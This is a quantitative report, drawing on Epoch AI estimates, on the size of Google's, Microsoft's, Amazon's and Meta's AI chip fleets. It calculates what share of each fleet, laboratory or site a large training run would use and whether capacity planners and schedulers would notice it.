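The estimate for Microsoft therefore depends mostly on one percentage, which comes from analysts' work on 2024. Each percentage point of the chips Nvidia has sold equals 130,000 H100e. Epoch AI also tried to calculate the 2025 shares directly from capital expenditure and got 18% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta. It regards these results as consistent with its main figures, given how little the companies reveal about their chip spending.

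Each company's share of AMD's sales is even less certain. The shares come from one firm's estimates for 2024, which Epoch AI extended to 2025. Epoch AI's range for Meta is 30% to 60% of the relevant AMD chips.

### From single figures to ranges

Almost every number in these calculations is uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a simulation thousands of times. Each run draws a random value for each price, share and margin from its plausible range, then calculates the size of the fleet. The estimate is the median result, and the reported range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

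For Google, the simulation gives 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e of TPUs, a difference of 1.4 million H100e. At the standard settings, a run of 10^27 FLOP occupies 325,000 H100e for 90 days, so the difference alone is enough for more than four such runs at once. A run of 10^25 FLOP occupies about 3,250 H100e, or roughly 0.1% of Google's TPUs even at the low end of the range.

The range for Google's whole fleet, 4.25 to 5.85 million, assumes that errors in the TPU estimate are independent of errors in the Nvidia estimate, so they sometimes offset each other. Epoch AI describes this as a simplification. If both estimates were too low or too high together, the range would be 4.0 to 6.1 million.

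Errors are also correlated across companies. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google all buy from Nvidia, so a mistake in the estimate of Nvidia's total sales would move the estimates for all four fleets in the same direction. Epoch AI's *FAQ* points out that two companies' ranges can therefore overlap even when their ranking is fairly certain. For example, Microsoft's range overlaps slightly with Meta's, but Meta is very unlikely to own more chips. Adding up the four fleets also cancels out less of the error than it would if the errors were independent.

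A simulation also covers only the uncertainties its makers included. Without the 36% revision of January 2026, today's estimate of 3.7 million H100e for Google's TPUs would be about 2.7 million, which is below the bottom of the current range. The correction to the estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chips was proportionally larger. Both corrections happened within three months, and each resulted from one new piece of information. The published ranges are therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

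### Chips sold and chips operating

The fleets in the table are chips that manufacturers have sold, and many of them were not yet running at the end of 2025. Before a chip can run, a server maker has to build it into a machine, and the owner then has to install and connect the machine in a data center with enough power.

Fleets are growing so fast that even a short delay removes a large part of the total. *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip sales on the data site Voronoi, puts Nvidia's sales in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of sales by all the suppliers it covers. That implies the suppliers together sold about 4.5 million H100e in three months, more than a fifth of everything sold by then. Google acquired 976,000 H100e of TPU capacity in the same three months, about a quarter of its total to date.

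Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100e worldwide were operating at the end of 2025 if chips start work one quarter after their sale. If they take two quarters, the figure is 12 million.

For individual companies, Epoch AI assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters. The resulting estimates are:

| Company | Owned, million H100e | Operating, million H100e | 90% range, operating |
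|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 to 4.55 |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 | About 2.6 | Not estimated |
| Amazon | 2.5 | About 2.1 | Not estimated |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.3 |

The figures for Google and Meta come from Epoch AI. The Microsoft figure assumes that 74% of its chips were running, the same fraction as at Meta. The Amazon figure applies that fraction to all its chips except Trainium2, because Amazon described those as fully subscribed, which suggests that customers were already using them.

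There is little direct evidence about the delay. The best comes from CoreWeave, which reported in 2025 that installation took about three months and had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. CoreWeave focuses almost entirely on installing AI chips, so it may be faster than a typical owner. Technical faults can also delay the whole industry. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many Blackwell systems for months after cloud companies received them.

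Using a single average delay can also mislead. Suppose two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest enter service immediately. Applying a one-year delay to every chip would leave out the chips delivered in the past year that went straight into service, and a fast-growing fleet has many of those.

The operating fleet better indicates what a company can train at a given moment, because chips in storage can't be used for training. The owned fleet is closer to what suppliers record. For Google, the two differ by 1.6 million H100e, which is as large as the width of the 90% range for the chips it owns.

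### A check through electric power

A data center can only run as many chips as it has electricity for. Its power capacity therefore gives a second estimate, which does not depend on chip prices or market shares:

H100e = megawatts × H100e per megawatt

The megawatts in this formula are IT power, the electricity used by the servers and their networking equipment, excluding cooling. An H100 with its share of the server needs about 1,470 watts, so a megawatt runs 680 of them. A Blackwell B200 needs about 2,080 watts but does 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic, so a megawatt of B200s equals 1,200 H100e.

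CoreWeave is a good test because it reports its capacity, which reached 850 megawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI matched each quarter's new megawatts to the chips Nvidia was selling at the time and estimated that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e. A simpler method multiplies CoreWeave's capacity by the number of H100e per megawatt at Stargate Abilene, a large campus in Texas where OpenAI rents computing power from Oracle. Epoch AI estimates 864 H100e per megawatt there, which would give CoreWeave 734,000 H100e, 6% less than the first estimate.

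OpenAI has disclosed its capacity too, about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to 1.74 million H100e, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch also made an estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, and got 1.64 million. Although the two methods have little in common, their estimates are within 6% of each other. Each estimate has a wide range.

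The same calculation is harder for a hyperscaler because its data centers also hold ordinary servers for websites, storage and business software, and their power would have to be subtracted from the total first. Epoch AI therefore estimates Google's and Meta's fleets from sales. The formula can still be used in reverse to estimate how much power each fleet should need. At about 1,000 H100e per megawatt for Google's mix of chips and 945 for Nvidia's, Google's operating fleet would have drawn up to 3.4 gigawatts of IT power, Microsoft's up to 2.7 and Meta's up to 1.8. If Meta turned out to have had only 1 gigawatt for AI at the end of 2025, the estimate of its fleet from sales would be far too high.

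Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would draw about 1.2 gigawatts, at Epoch AI's estimate of 871 watts each. The rest of its operating fleet would need about the same amount of power, assuming it is mostly Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI's estimate of Meta's chips can be checked against Meta's own forecast. In January 2024, Meta said it expected to have computing power equal to 600,000 H100s by the end of that year. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had 603,000 H100e of Nvidia chips and 220,000 H100e of AMD chips by then. If the forecast covered only Nvidia chips, the two figures nearly match. If it also included AMD chips, either Meta exceeded its forecast by more than a third or Epoch AI's estimate is too high. Meta has not confirmed what it bought.

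A company's gigawatt figure may refer to the power of its chips alone or of the whole data center, and companies do not always make clear which they mean. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculates that the chips it tracked, over 15 million H100e, would alone draw more than 10 gigawatts, or about 1 gigawatt for every 1.5 million H100e. With servers, networking and cooling, a data center needs roughly twice as much power, so 1 gigawatt of data center power supports only about 750,000 H100e.

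New capacity announced in 2026 holds more computing power per gigawatt than older data centers do, so it is also a mistake to use last year's ratio for this year's chips. Epoch AI estimates that 1 gigawatt of IT power corresponds to about 600,000 of the TPUv7s that Anthropic has ordered from Broadcom. That is 1.4 million H100e, about 40% more than Google's average per gigawatt at the end of 2025.

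### Chips that the totals leave out

Epoch AI doesn't count Microsoft's and Meta's own accelerators, Maia and MTIA, because it says they are produced in far smaller numbers than Google's and Amazon's chips. Omdia's figures for 2024 suggest otherwise for Meta. heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* reports those figures as 1.5 million MTIA chips in operation, as many as Google's TPUs, and 200,000 Maia chips. Epoch AI mentions only "hundreds of thousands" of MTIAs.

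Meta's spending makes the higher figure of 1.5 million MTIAs hard to interpret. Meta paid Broadcom, its partner for custom chips, about $987 million in 2024. If that bought all 1.5 million, they cost around $660 each, compared with about $2,700 for Google's small TPUv5e. Either the MTIAs are very modest chips, or Meta bought many of them in other years, or the count is too high. If the count were right and each chip had a fifth of an H100's computing power, they would increase Meta's fleet by 0.3 million H100e, or 13%.

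### What a fleet can do in practice

H100e measures only peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, but some chips suit training better than others. Google built its TPUv5p and TPUv7 mainly for training. It optimized the cheaper TPUv5e and TPUv6e for inference, so it gave them less memory. Epoch AI's total counts both kinds by arithmetic speed alone. A large training run would probably use the training chips first, so it could use a much larger share of them than of Google's whole TPU fleet.

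### Rented, shared and retired chips

A company may control more chips than it owns. In early 2026, CoreWeave received 45% of its revenue from one customer, almost certainly Microsoft. If Microsoft had the same share of CoreWeave's chips, that added about 350,000 H100e, or a tenth, to its own fleet. Meta's rented capacity was still small at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates it at 91,000 H100e, with a range from zero to 280,000. Google also has a deal to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX beginning in October 2026. These are probably Blackwells, which would be equivalent to about 280,000 H100e.

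Ownership can be unclear in other ways. Outside investors will own part of Hyperion, a data center that Meta is building, and some companies borrow money against their chips. Epoch AI assigns chips to the company that appears to control them, without strict legal or financial criteria, and advises against using its figures to value a company's assets.

Counting every TPU as Google's also no longer works. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUv7s, and Epoch AI expects it to own 10% to 20% of the TPUs produced in 2026. Adding that year's whole production to Google's fleet would overstate the fleet by perhaps a million H100e or more.

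Retired chips barely affect the total so far. Epoch AI adds up purchases since 2022, so its total includes chips that owners have since scrapped. In the year to January 2023, Nvidia's computing revenue was $11.3 billion, enough for about 0.9 million A100s, the H100's predecessor, at $12,000 each. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so if owners had scrapped them all, the world total would fall by only 0.3 million H100e, or 1.5%. AI chips probably last three to six years, so the correction will grow as the much larger purchases of 2023 and 2024 reach that age.

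## Divide the run by the fleet

At the standard settings (90 days, 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization), a run of 10^26 FLOP occupies 32,500 H100s. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the run would take 0.65% of its chips. The table gives the chip share for all three run sizes and all four fleets.

| Company | Fleet at end of 2025, million H100e | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
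|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 0.065% | 0.65% | 6.5% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 9% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 0.13% | 1.3% | 13% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 0.14% | 1.4% | 14% |

A training run of 10^25 FLOP uses at most 1 chip in 700. A run of 10^27 FLOP uses about 1 chip in 15 at Google and 1 in 7 at Meta.

These shares are based on every chip a company owns, including chips still waiting to be installed. Of the chips that were probably operating at the end of 2025, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses 1.0% at Google, 1.3% at Microsoft, 1.5% at Amazon and 1.9% at Meta.

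Meta's Behemoth, a real training run, used 32,000 GPUs, almost exactly the number in the standard case. Meta's fleet at the end of 2024 was about 823,000 H100e, so if the GPUs were H100s, Behemoth used 3.9% of it. A year later, the same number of chips was 1.4% of the fleet.

### One case in full

The steps below calculate both kinds of share for a run of 10^26 FLOP on Google's chips.

1. Length of the run: 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day = 7.776 × 10^6 seconds.
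2. Useful speed of one H100: 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.40 = 3.956 × 10^14 FLOP/s.
3. Work done by one H100: 3.956 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 7.776 × 10^6 seconds = 3.076 × 10^21 FLOP.
4. Chips needed: 10^26 FLOP / 3.076 × 10^21 FLOP per chip = 32,500 chips.
5. Chip share: 32,500 H100e / 5,000,000 H100e = 0.65%.
6. Chip-hours of the run: 32,500 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 70.2 million.
7. Chip-hours of the fleet in a year: 5,000,000 chips × 8,760 hours = 43.8 billion.
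8. Chip-hour share: 70.2 million / 43.8 billion = 0.16%.

For another company, only the fleet in steps 5 and 7 changes. If a developer has disclosed how many chips it used, the calculation can start at step 5 once that number is converted to H100e. The sales data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* imply that AMD's MI300X counts as 1.3 H100e, Google's TPUv6e as 0.93, its TPUv5p as 0.46 and its TPUv5e as 0.20.

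### The same runs against the fleets of late 2026

Epoch AI's latest final figures for individual companies are for the end of 2025, so the size of a newer fleet has to be projected from chip sales. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Manufacturers sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. At that growth rate they would sell about 33 million in 2026, which would multiply the world total by 2.6, from 20 million to 53 million. Li also puts the growth of computing capacity over a year at 2.6 times in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

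If each of the four fleets grew at the same rate, the shares at the end of 2026 would be:

| Company | Projected fleet, million H100e | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.0 | 0.025% | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Microsoft | 9.1 | 0.036% | 0.36% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 6.5 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Meta | 6.0 | 0.054% | 0.54% | 5.4% |

Broadcom's deliveries provide a check on the figure for Google. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the three months to 2 August 2026. These equaled 2 million H100e, double the previous quarter's computing power, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The two quarters total about 3 million H100e. If Anthropic received 10% to 20% of that, Google's fleet had reached about 7.5 million H100e by early August, excluding any Nvidia chips it bought in 2026. The table's growth rate gives 8.9 million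 at that date. Nvidia chips and the TPUs delivered in January would have to account for the 1.4 million difference, which is plausible because Google takes about 9% of Nvidia's sales.

The other three projections have no such check and may be too high. Nvidia told investors that customers outside the five largest hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026, according to Epoch AI. If Microsoft, Amazon and Meta only doubled their fleets during the year, a run would use a 30% larger share of each fleet than the table shows. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then use 0.7% of Meta's chips.

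The right fleet also depends on when the run took place. The first table applies to a run that began in January 2026, and the second to one that began in November.

By this calculation, the 2026 models used small shares of a hyperscaler's fleet. Most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP each. If Anthropic trained them on Amazon's chips, each used less than 1.3% of the fleet Amazon had at the start of the year. GPT-6 Astra is the largest run with a published chip count, at more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, or about 250,000 H100e. If all of them belonged to Microsoft, the run used 7% of Microsoft's fleet at the end of 2025, or 2.8% of its projected fleet a year later. OpenAI also has other hosts, so the run may have used a much smaller share of Microsoft's fleet.

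### Share of a year's chip-hours

The chip-share tables show how much of the fleet is unavailable for other work during a run. The next table shows how much of a year's capacity the run uses, assuming the fleet stays at its end-of-2025 size.

| Company | Chip-hours in a year, billion | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 43.8 | 0.016% | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | 30.7 | 0.023% | 0.23% | 2.3% |
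| Amazon | 21.9 | 0.032% | 0.32% | 3.2% |
| Meta | 20.1 | 0.035% | 0.35% | 3.5% |

Each run's share of the year's chip-hours is about a quarter of its share of the chips, because 90 days is about a quarter of a year. The difference matters most for the largest run. At Meta, a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy one chip in seven for three months, which other teams would notice, but it would use 3.5% of the year's chip-hours.

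Google's fleet provides 70 million chip-hours, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, in 14 hours. Meta's fleet takes about 30 hours.

Fleet growth lowers these shares further. A fleet that grows steadily by a factor of 2.6 over a year averages about 1.7 times its starting size. For a run of 10^26 FLOP during 2026, that growth reduces the chip-hour share from 0.16% to about 0.10% at Google, and from 0.35% to 0.21% at Meta.

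### Low and high cases

The standard case fixes four inputs that an outsider may not know. As before, duration ranges from 60 to 180 days, precision from 8-bit at full gain to 16-bit, utilization from 30% to 50%, and fleet size over the 90% range for each fleet.

A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 6,500 H100s if the first three all reduce the number of chips, and 65,000 if they all increase it. The outer columns of the next table show the smaller number divided by the top of each fleet's range and the larger number divided by the bottom.

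The inner columns treat the four errors as independent and combine them on a logarithmic scale, as for the chip count. For Google, the upward factors of 1.5 for duration, 1.33 for utilization and 1.18 for fleet size combine to 1.7.

| Company | All four low | Combined low | Standard | Combined high | All four high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.11% | 0.24% | 0.65% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | 0.15% | 0.33% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
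| Amazon | 0.21% | 0.47% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Meta | 0.23% | 0.51% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 3.5% |

These chip shares are for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and they also scale with the size of the run. A run of 10^25 FLOP would use less than 0.4% of any of the four fleets, even in the highest case. For 10^27 FLOP, the outer range at Meta is 2.3% to 35% of the fleet.

When only one input changes at a time, duration moves the share of Google's chips the most, from 0.33% to 0.98%, a factor of three. Precision moves it from 0.33% to 0.65%, a factor of two, and utilization moves it from 0.52% to 0.87%. Uncertainty about the size of Google's fleet moves it the least, from 0.56% to 0.76%.

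Chip counts sometimes contain large errors. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100e from its world total after finding that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from those of unlisted owners. But an error of 1 million H100e in either direction in Google's fleet would only move the share to 0.54% or 0.81%. Learning the run's start and end dates would therefore improve an outsider's estimate of the share more than a more exact count of the fleet would.

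For chip-hour share, duration drops out and precision becomes the largest source of error. The outer range for Google is then 0.05% to 0.25%.

The low end of these ranges is less likely than the high end. It depends on 8-bit training doubling a chip's useful speed, and neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Behemoth came close to that. Without this assumption, the lowest figure for Google rises from 0.11% to 0.22%. The share is also higher if reinforcement learning makes up half of the FLOP, because the standard run then needs 62,700 H100s (1.25% of Google's fleet) instead of 32,500. If only part of the fleet is operating, the highest case reaches 2.5% at Google and 5% at Meta.

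Spare racks held for a training run also count toward its chip share, because other work can't use them even while they are idle. Google's optical switches can replace a failed rack with a spare within milliseconds, which limits the time lost to failures, according to an interview with its head of AI infrastructure, Amin Vahdat, that 张 reports in *谷歌AI基建主管谈*.

### Common mistakes

Mixing 16-bit and 8-bit speeds usually halves the answer. The standard run needs chips with a combined 16-bit peak of 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Epoch AI rates an H100 at 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit, so Google's 5 million H100e have a combined 8-bit peak of 9.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Dividing the run's peak by Google's gives 0.32%, half the correct share. Dividing chips by chips, or using the same number format for both speeds, avoids this error.

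Even then, calculations involving Nvidia's Rubin chips need extra care. A 16-bit run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 71,000 H100e of Rubin chips, which is 0.8% of Microsoft's projected fleet at the end of 2026, instead of 0.36%.

Comparing new chips with a raw count of old ones can be even more misleading. In Epoch AI's data, Google had received about 5.7 million TPUs between late 2022 and early November 2025. About 2.4 million of them were TPUv5e, each a fifth as fast as an H100, and all 5.7 million together equaled only 3.1 million H100e. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 14,000 of the newer TPUv7, or 32,500 H100e. The run therefore uses 1.0% of Google's TPU capacity, though dividing 14,000 by 5.7 million gives only 0.25%.

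Announcements are a poor guide to how many chips a company has running. According to Epoch AI, Google had reportedly ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by August 2024. These would equal about 1 million H100e, most of the Nvidia computing power that Google is thought to have owned at the end of 2025. Customers canceled or delayed at least some of their orders for this generation when the racks overheated. Oracle reportedly planned to install 400,000 GB200s at Stargate Abilene in Texas. About 100,000 Blackwells were in place there by September 2025, and the installation was still incomplete in April 2026.

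Even chips that have left the factory may not be in use yet. Broadcom's CEO, Hock Tan, told analysts in September 2026 that the company could ship "significantly more" but wondered whether customers would deploy the chips on time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, a specialist cloud provider, had 781,000 of its 852,000 H100e running at the end of 2025, or 92%. The estimated share at Google was only 68%.

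Another error is to treat all of a developer's computing power as one training run. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers research, training and inference together. Its best guess is that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total. Treating that share as the size of a Gemini training run would give more than 2 million H100e, about 70 times as many as the standard run of 10^26 FLOP uses.

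A developer's rented chips are only part of its host's fleet, and the developer may have several hosts. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equal to 470,000 H100e, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic was the only or main user. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 7% of that campus but 1.3% of Amazon's fleet, so treating the campus as the whole fleet makes the share five times too high. Some of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e belong to Oracle and CoreWeave, so OpenAI uses less of Microsoft's fleet than the half that its total would suggest. When a run uses several hosts, each host's share counts only the chips it supplied.

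## Check whether the run would stand out in capacity plans and chip orders

A hyperscaler divides its AI chips among cloud customers, product teams and its in-house laboratory, so no planner allocates the whole fleet as one pool. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses 0.65% of Google's fleet, but Google's planners would compare it with the laboratory's chips, the newest chips, or the chips at the site where it has to fit.

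### How companies divide their fleets

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has given a rough split. Its chief financial officer said that Google Cloud used about half of the company's machine-learning compute in 2025 and would use just over half in 2026. Not all of the cloud half goes to outside customers' own projects, because it also runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI counts that work as part of Google DeepMind's compute. It assumes that DeepMind gets 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

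DeepMind's share = 0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 46%

Both percentages involve what Epoch AI calls "significant guesswork", and it gives a range of 32% to 67% for the result. Other evidence also suggests a large share. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training, probably including research, took about 40% of Google's capacity. Alphabet also spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that is mostly shared AI research. That is nearly 90% of what OpenAI spent on research and development, and from this Epoch AI infers that DeepMind had on the order of a million H100e for research alone.

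Meta has no cloud division, but it needs many chips for recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads people see. In early 2025, Meta said most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business rather than generative AI. In mid-2025, some analysts guessed that recommenders used 50% to 60% of its GPUs. Meta then hired heavily for its AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and promised it more compute. Epoch AI estimates the lab's share of Meta's operating chips at 52%, with a range of 33% to 81%.

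Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI labs, but Epoch AI presumes these labs use much less compute than Google's and Meta's. Planners at Microsoft and Amazon would more likely see a frontier run as part of a tenant's contract. A single tenant can use a large share of one type of chip. If Trainium2 chips made up half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025, Anthropic was using about 58% of all the Trainium2 chips Amazon had installed.

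Companies that rent chips also divide them among different uses. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025 and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, it used more than half for research.

### The share of a laboratory, a chip generation or a site

The next table divides the standard runs by these smaller pools, all at the end of 2025.

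| Pool | Size, million H100e | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all hosts | 1.74 | 0.19% | 1.9% | 19% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 0.21% | 2.1% | 21% |
| Anthropic, all hosts | 1.19 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 27% |
| OpenAI's Blackwell chips | About 1.1 | 0.3% | 3% | 30% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.33% | 3.3% | 33% |
| OpenAI's research | About 0.9 | 0.36% | 3.6% | 36% |
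| Project Rainier, Indiana | 0.47 | 0.7% | 7% | 69% |

A run takes about three times as large a share of DeepMind's compute as of Google's whole fleet. A run of 10^25 FLOP still takes less than 1% of every pool in the table. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes between 2% and 7%, and a run of 10^27 FLOP takes at least a fifth of nearly every pool.

It is uncertain how much compute the laboratories have. Using Epoch AI's ranges, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 13% to 32% of DeepMind's compute and 20% to 54% of the compute at Meta's laboratory. These totals also include chips that serve users. If DeepMind had a million H100e for research, the largest run would take a third of them.

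A developer may want only the newest chips for an important run. OpenAI is the only large user for which Epoch AI has estimated the mix of chip generations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet had about three of Nvidia's older Hopper chips for every two Blackwells. At 2.5 H100e each, the Blackwells supplied about 63% of the fleet's computing power.

In a fast-growing fleet, the newest chips soon make up most of the total. Google's fleet grew from 1.36 million H100e to 4.98 million during 2025, so chips delivered that year made up nearly three-quarters of it. Just after a new generation arrives, a company has far fewer of the newest chips. If it had received only 100,000 H100e of a new chip, a run of 10^26 FLOP would use a third of them. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, the company would have to wait for more or also use older chips.

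Requiring the run to fit at a single site narrows the choice further. If Trainium2 chips trained as efficiently as H100s, a run of 10^27 FLOP would use 69% of Amazon's Project Rainier campus for 90 days, or the whole campus for 62 days. At the end of 2024, Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its Llama 4 models. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use a third of a cluster that size, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would need more than three such clusters.

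Site managers would therefore notice runs that barely show up in the company's totals. A run can extend beyond one site, though, since Meta has trained models across several buildings at once. That spreads the run over more managers, but somebody also has to coordinate the network between the buildings.

### What a run looks like in a plan

Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other laboratories. The 900,000 H100 equivalents that OpenAI had for research at the end of 2025 could supply 7.9 billion chip-hours in a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 70 million of those chip-hours, or 0.9%, and a run of 10^27 FLOP needs 9%.

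The capacity plan for such a laboratory already contains many requests for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, any of which can need thousands of chips. Meta trains its large recommender models on "thousands" of GPUs, according to Epoch AI. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,250 H100s, so a planner at Meta could not distinguish it from a new advertising model by chip count alone.

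In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic has published some figures of its own. Safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development during the week of 13 to 20 July, and research driven by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

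Both figures show how large the other items are, not what share a final run takes. Suppose Anthropic had 600,000 H100e for research, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for its total at the end of 2025. Safety work would then take 36,000 H100e and AI-driven research 72,000. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 32,500, slightly less than safety work. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than half of the research compute and be the largest item in the week's figures. Anthropic had probably acquired many more chips by July, which would make both runs a smaller share of the total.

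A final run may be easier to distinguish by its duration than by its size. An experiment on 30,000 chips might end after a few days, but the standard run uses the same number for three months and has to keep them connected. Planners who schedule individual jobs would see this difference, but it wouldn't show in each team's monthly totals.

### How planners allocate the chips

Meta has described how it plans AI training capacity. Each product group forecasts its needs for every quarter of the next five years, including the type and number of accelerators, how long it needs them, and supporting services such as storage. A central team combines the forecasts into a quarterly plan that fits the budget and the available power and space. Company leaders then review the plan and decide which requests offer the best return. Meta orders more servers only after they approve the plan.

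The approved plan becomes a set of "capacity contracts", internal promises that a group will get certain resources for a certain period. The planning data also include the largest number of accelerators that Meta can allocate together to one job. When engineers start a training job, they have to choose which budget it counts against.

A run of any of the three sizes would therefore leave a record at Meta, including a job entry and a budget, and the planners would know whether enough connected chips existed to run it. But a group that already had a contract for a million H100e could probably start a run on 32,500 of them without asking for more chips. The leaders would have approved the total months earlier, perhaps with no particular run in mind.

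Meta uses a scheduler called MAST to choose which jobs run when there are too few chips for all of them. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system when Meta had tens of thousands of GPUs, so the scale is outdated, but the method is still informative. Each team has a quota at each priority level. Jobs beyond a team's quota run at the lowest priority, and MAST can interrupt them whenever more important work arrives, after saving their progress so they can resume later.

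Meta's training clusters were always full, mostly because low-priority experiments used whatever capacity was left. When a large run begins on a full cluster, the scheduler stops some experiments to make room, so total use stays the same. The teams whose experiments stopped would notice, although interruptions were routine for them.

Before MAST, users chose a data center region themselves, and some regions had far more demand than others. In the most overloaded region, high-priority jobs needed 2.63 times as many GPUs as it had. MAST reduced this ratio to 0.98 by placing jobs across all regions, so better scheduling can make room for a run that local managers would have had to refuse.

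Google's scheduler treats the largest jobs even more favorably. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, studied the TPUs that Google uses for its own work. They measured the efficiency of the fleet as a product of three fractions:

ML Productivity Goodput = scheduling goodput × runtime goodput × program goodput

Scheduling goodput is the fraction of chip-time in which jobs simultaneously have all the chips they need. Runtime goodput is the fraction of that time in which the jobs make progress that survives a failure. Program goodput compares the calculation's speed with its theoretical best.

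Scheduling goodput exceeded 95% for jobs of every size. It was highest for very small jobs, which fit almost anywhere, and for "extra-large" jobs, which need the most TPUs. Extra-large jobs take so long to restart that the scheduler avoids interrupting them and evicts medium-sized jobs instead. Extra-large jobs also took up a growing share of the fleet over one year, so another one would be less unusual at the end of that year than at the start.

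The remaining 5% or less, which was not fully allocated, is a rough measure of slack. If Google used half of its 3.4 million operating H100e internally, the slack was at most about 85,000 H100e. That is more than two and a half times what a run of 10^26 FLOP needs, but only about a quarter of what a run of 10^27 FLOP needs. A run could not just take these chips, because they sit in scattered groups and a training job needs chips connected in a particular layout. The scheduler may have to move or stop other jobs first. Wongpanich and colleagues add that Google may deliberately leave some machines underused so that important jobs can start quickly.

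These studies describe two companies' internal work. At Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, customers' engineers do much of the equivalent planning and scheduling within the capacity they rent.

### Does the run displace paying work?

If customers want every available chip, a training run has to take capacity from somebody, so even a modest run would be noticeable. There is good evidence that capacity was short in 2026. By May, hourly GPU prices had risen about 30% that year, and Epoch AI thought purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. In October, Amazon's cloud division said it was sold out into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026), an industry newsletter.

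The investment bank Jefferies estimated that customers wanted 21.1 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2025, while only 8.9 gigawatts were operational. *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply by 12 GW* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, attributes the gap to shortages of labor, equipment and power. The estimate is weaker evidence than the price rise because it covers data centers in general and customers may ask several providers for the same capacity.

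When a cloud company signs a contract to rent out chips, it gives up the chance to rent them to other customers. The tenant then decides whether to use the chips for training, experiments or inference, and chips used for one are unavailable for the others. If Anthropic trains a model on chips it has already rented from Amazon, Amazon's other customers have as much capacity as before, even if the cloud is sold out.

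In-house laboratories are in a similar position once they have their allocation. A new run mostly competes with the laboratory's own experiments, which a scheduler like MAST interrupts first. Paying customers lose capacity only if the company reassigns some of it to the laboratory.

During 2025, Google added about 10,000 H100e a day, so setting aside 32,500 for a run of 10^26 FLOP would affect other users as much as receiving new chips about three days late. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, the equivalent delay is 33 days. Meta added about 4,100 H100e a day, so its equivalent delays are 8 and 80 days. Installation alone takes weeks to months, so hardly anyone could detect a delay of three or eight days, but a delay of 80 days would upset many teams' plans.

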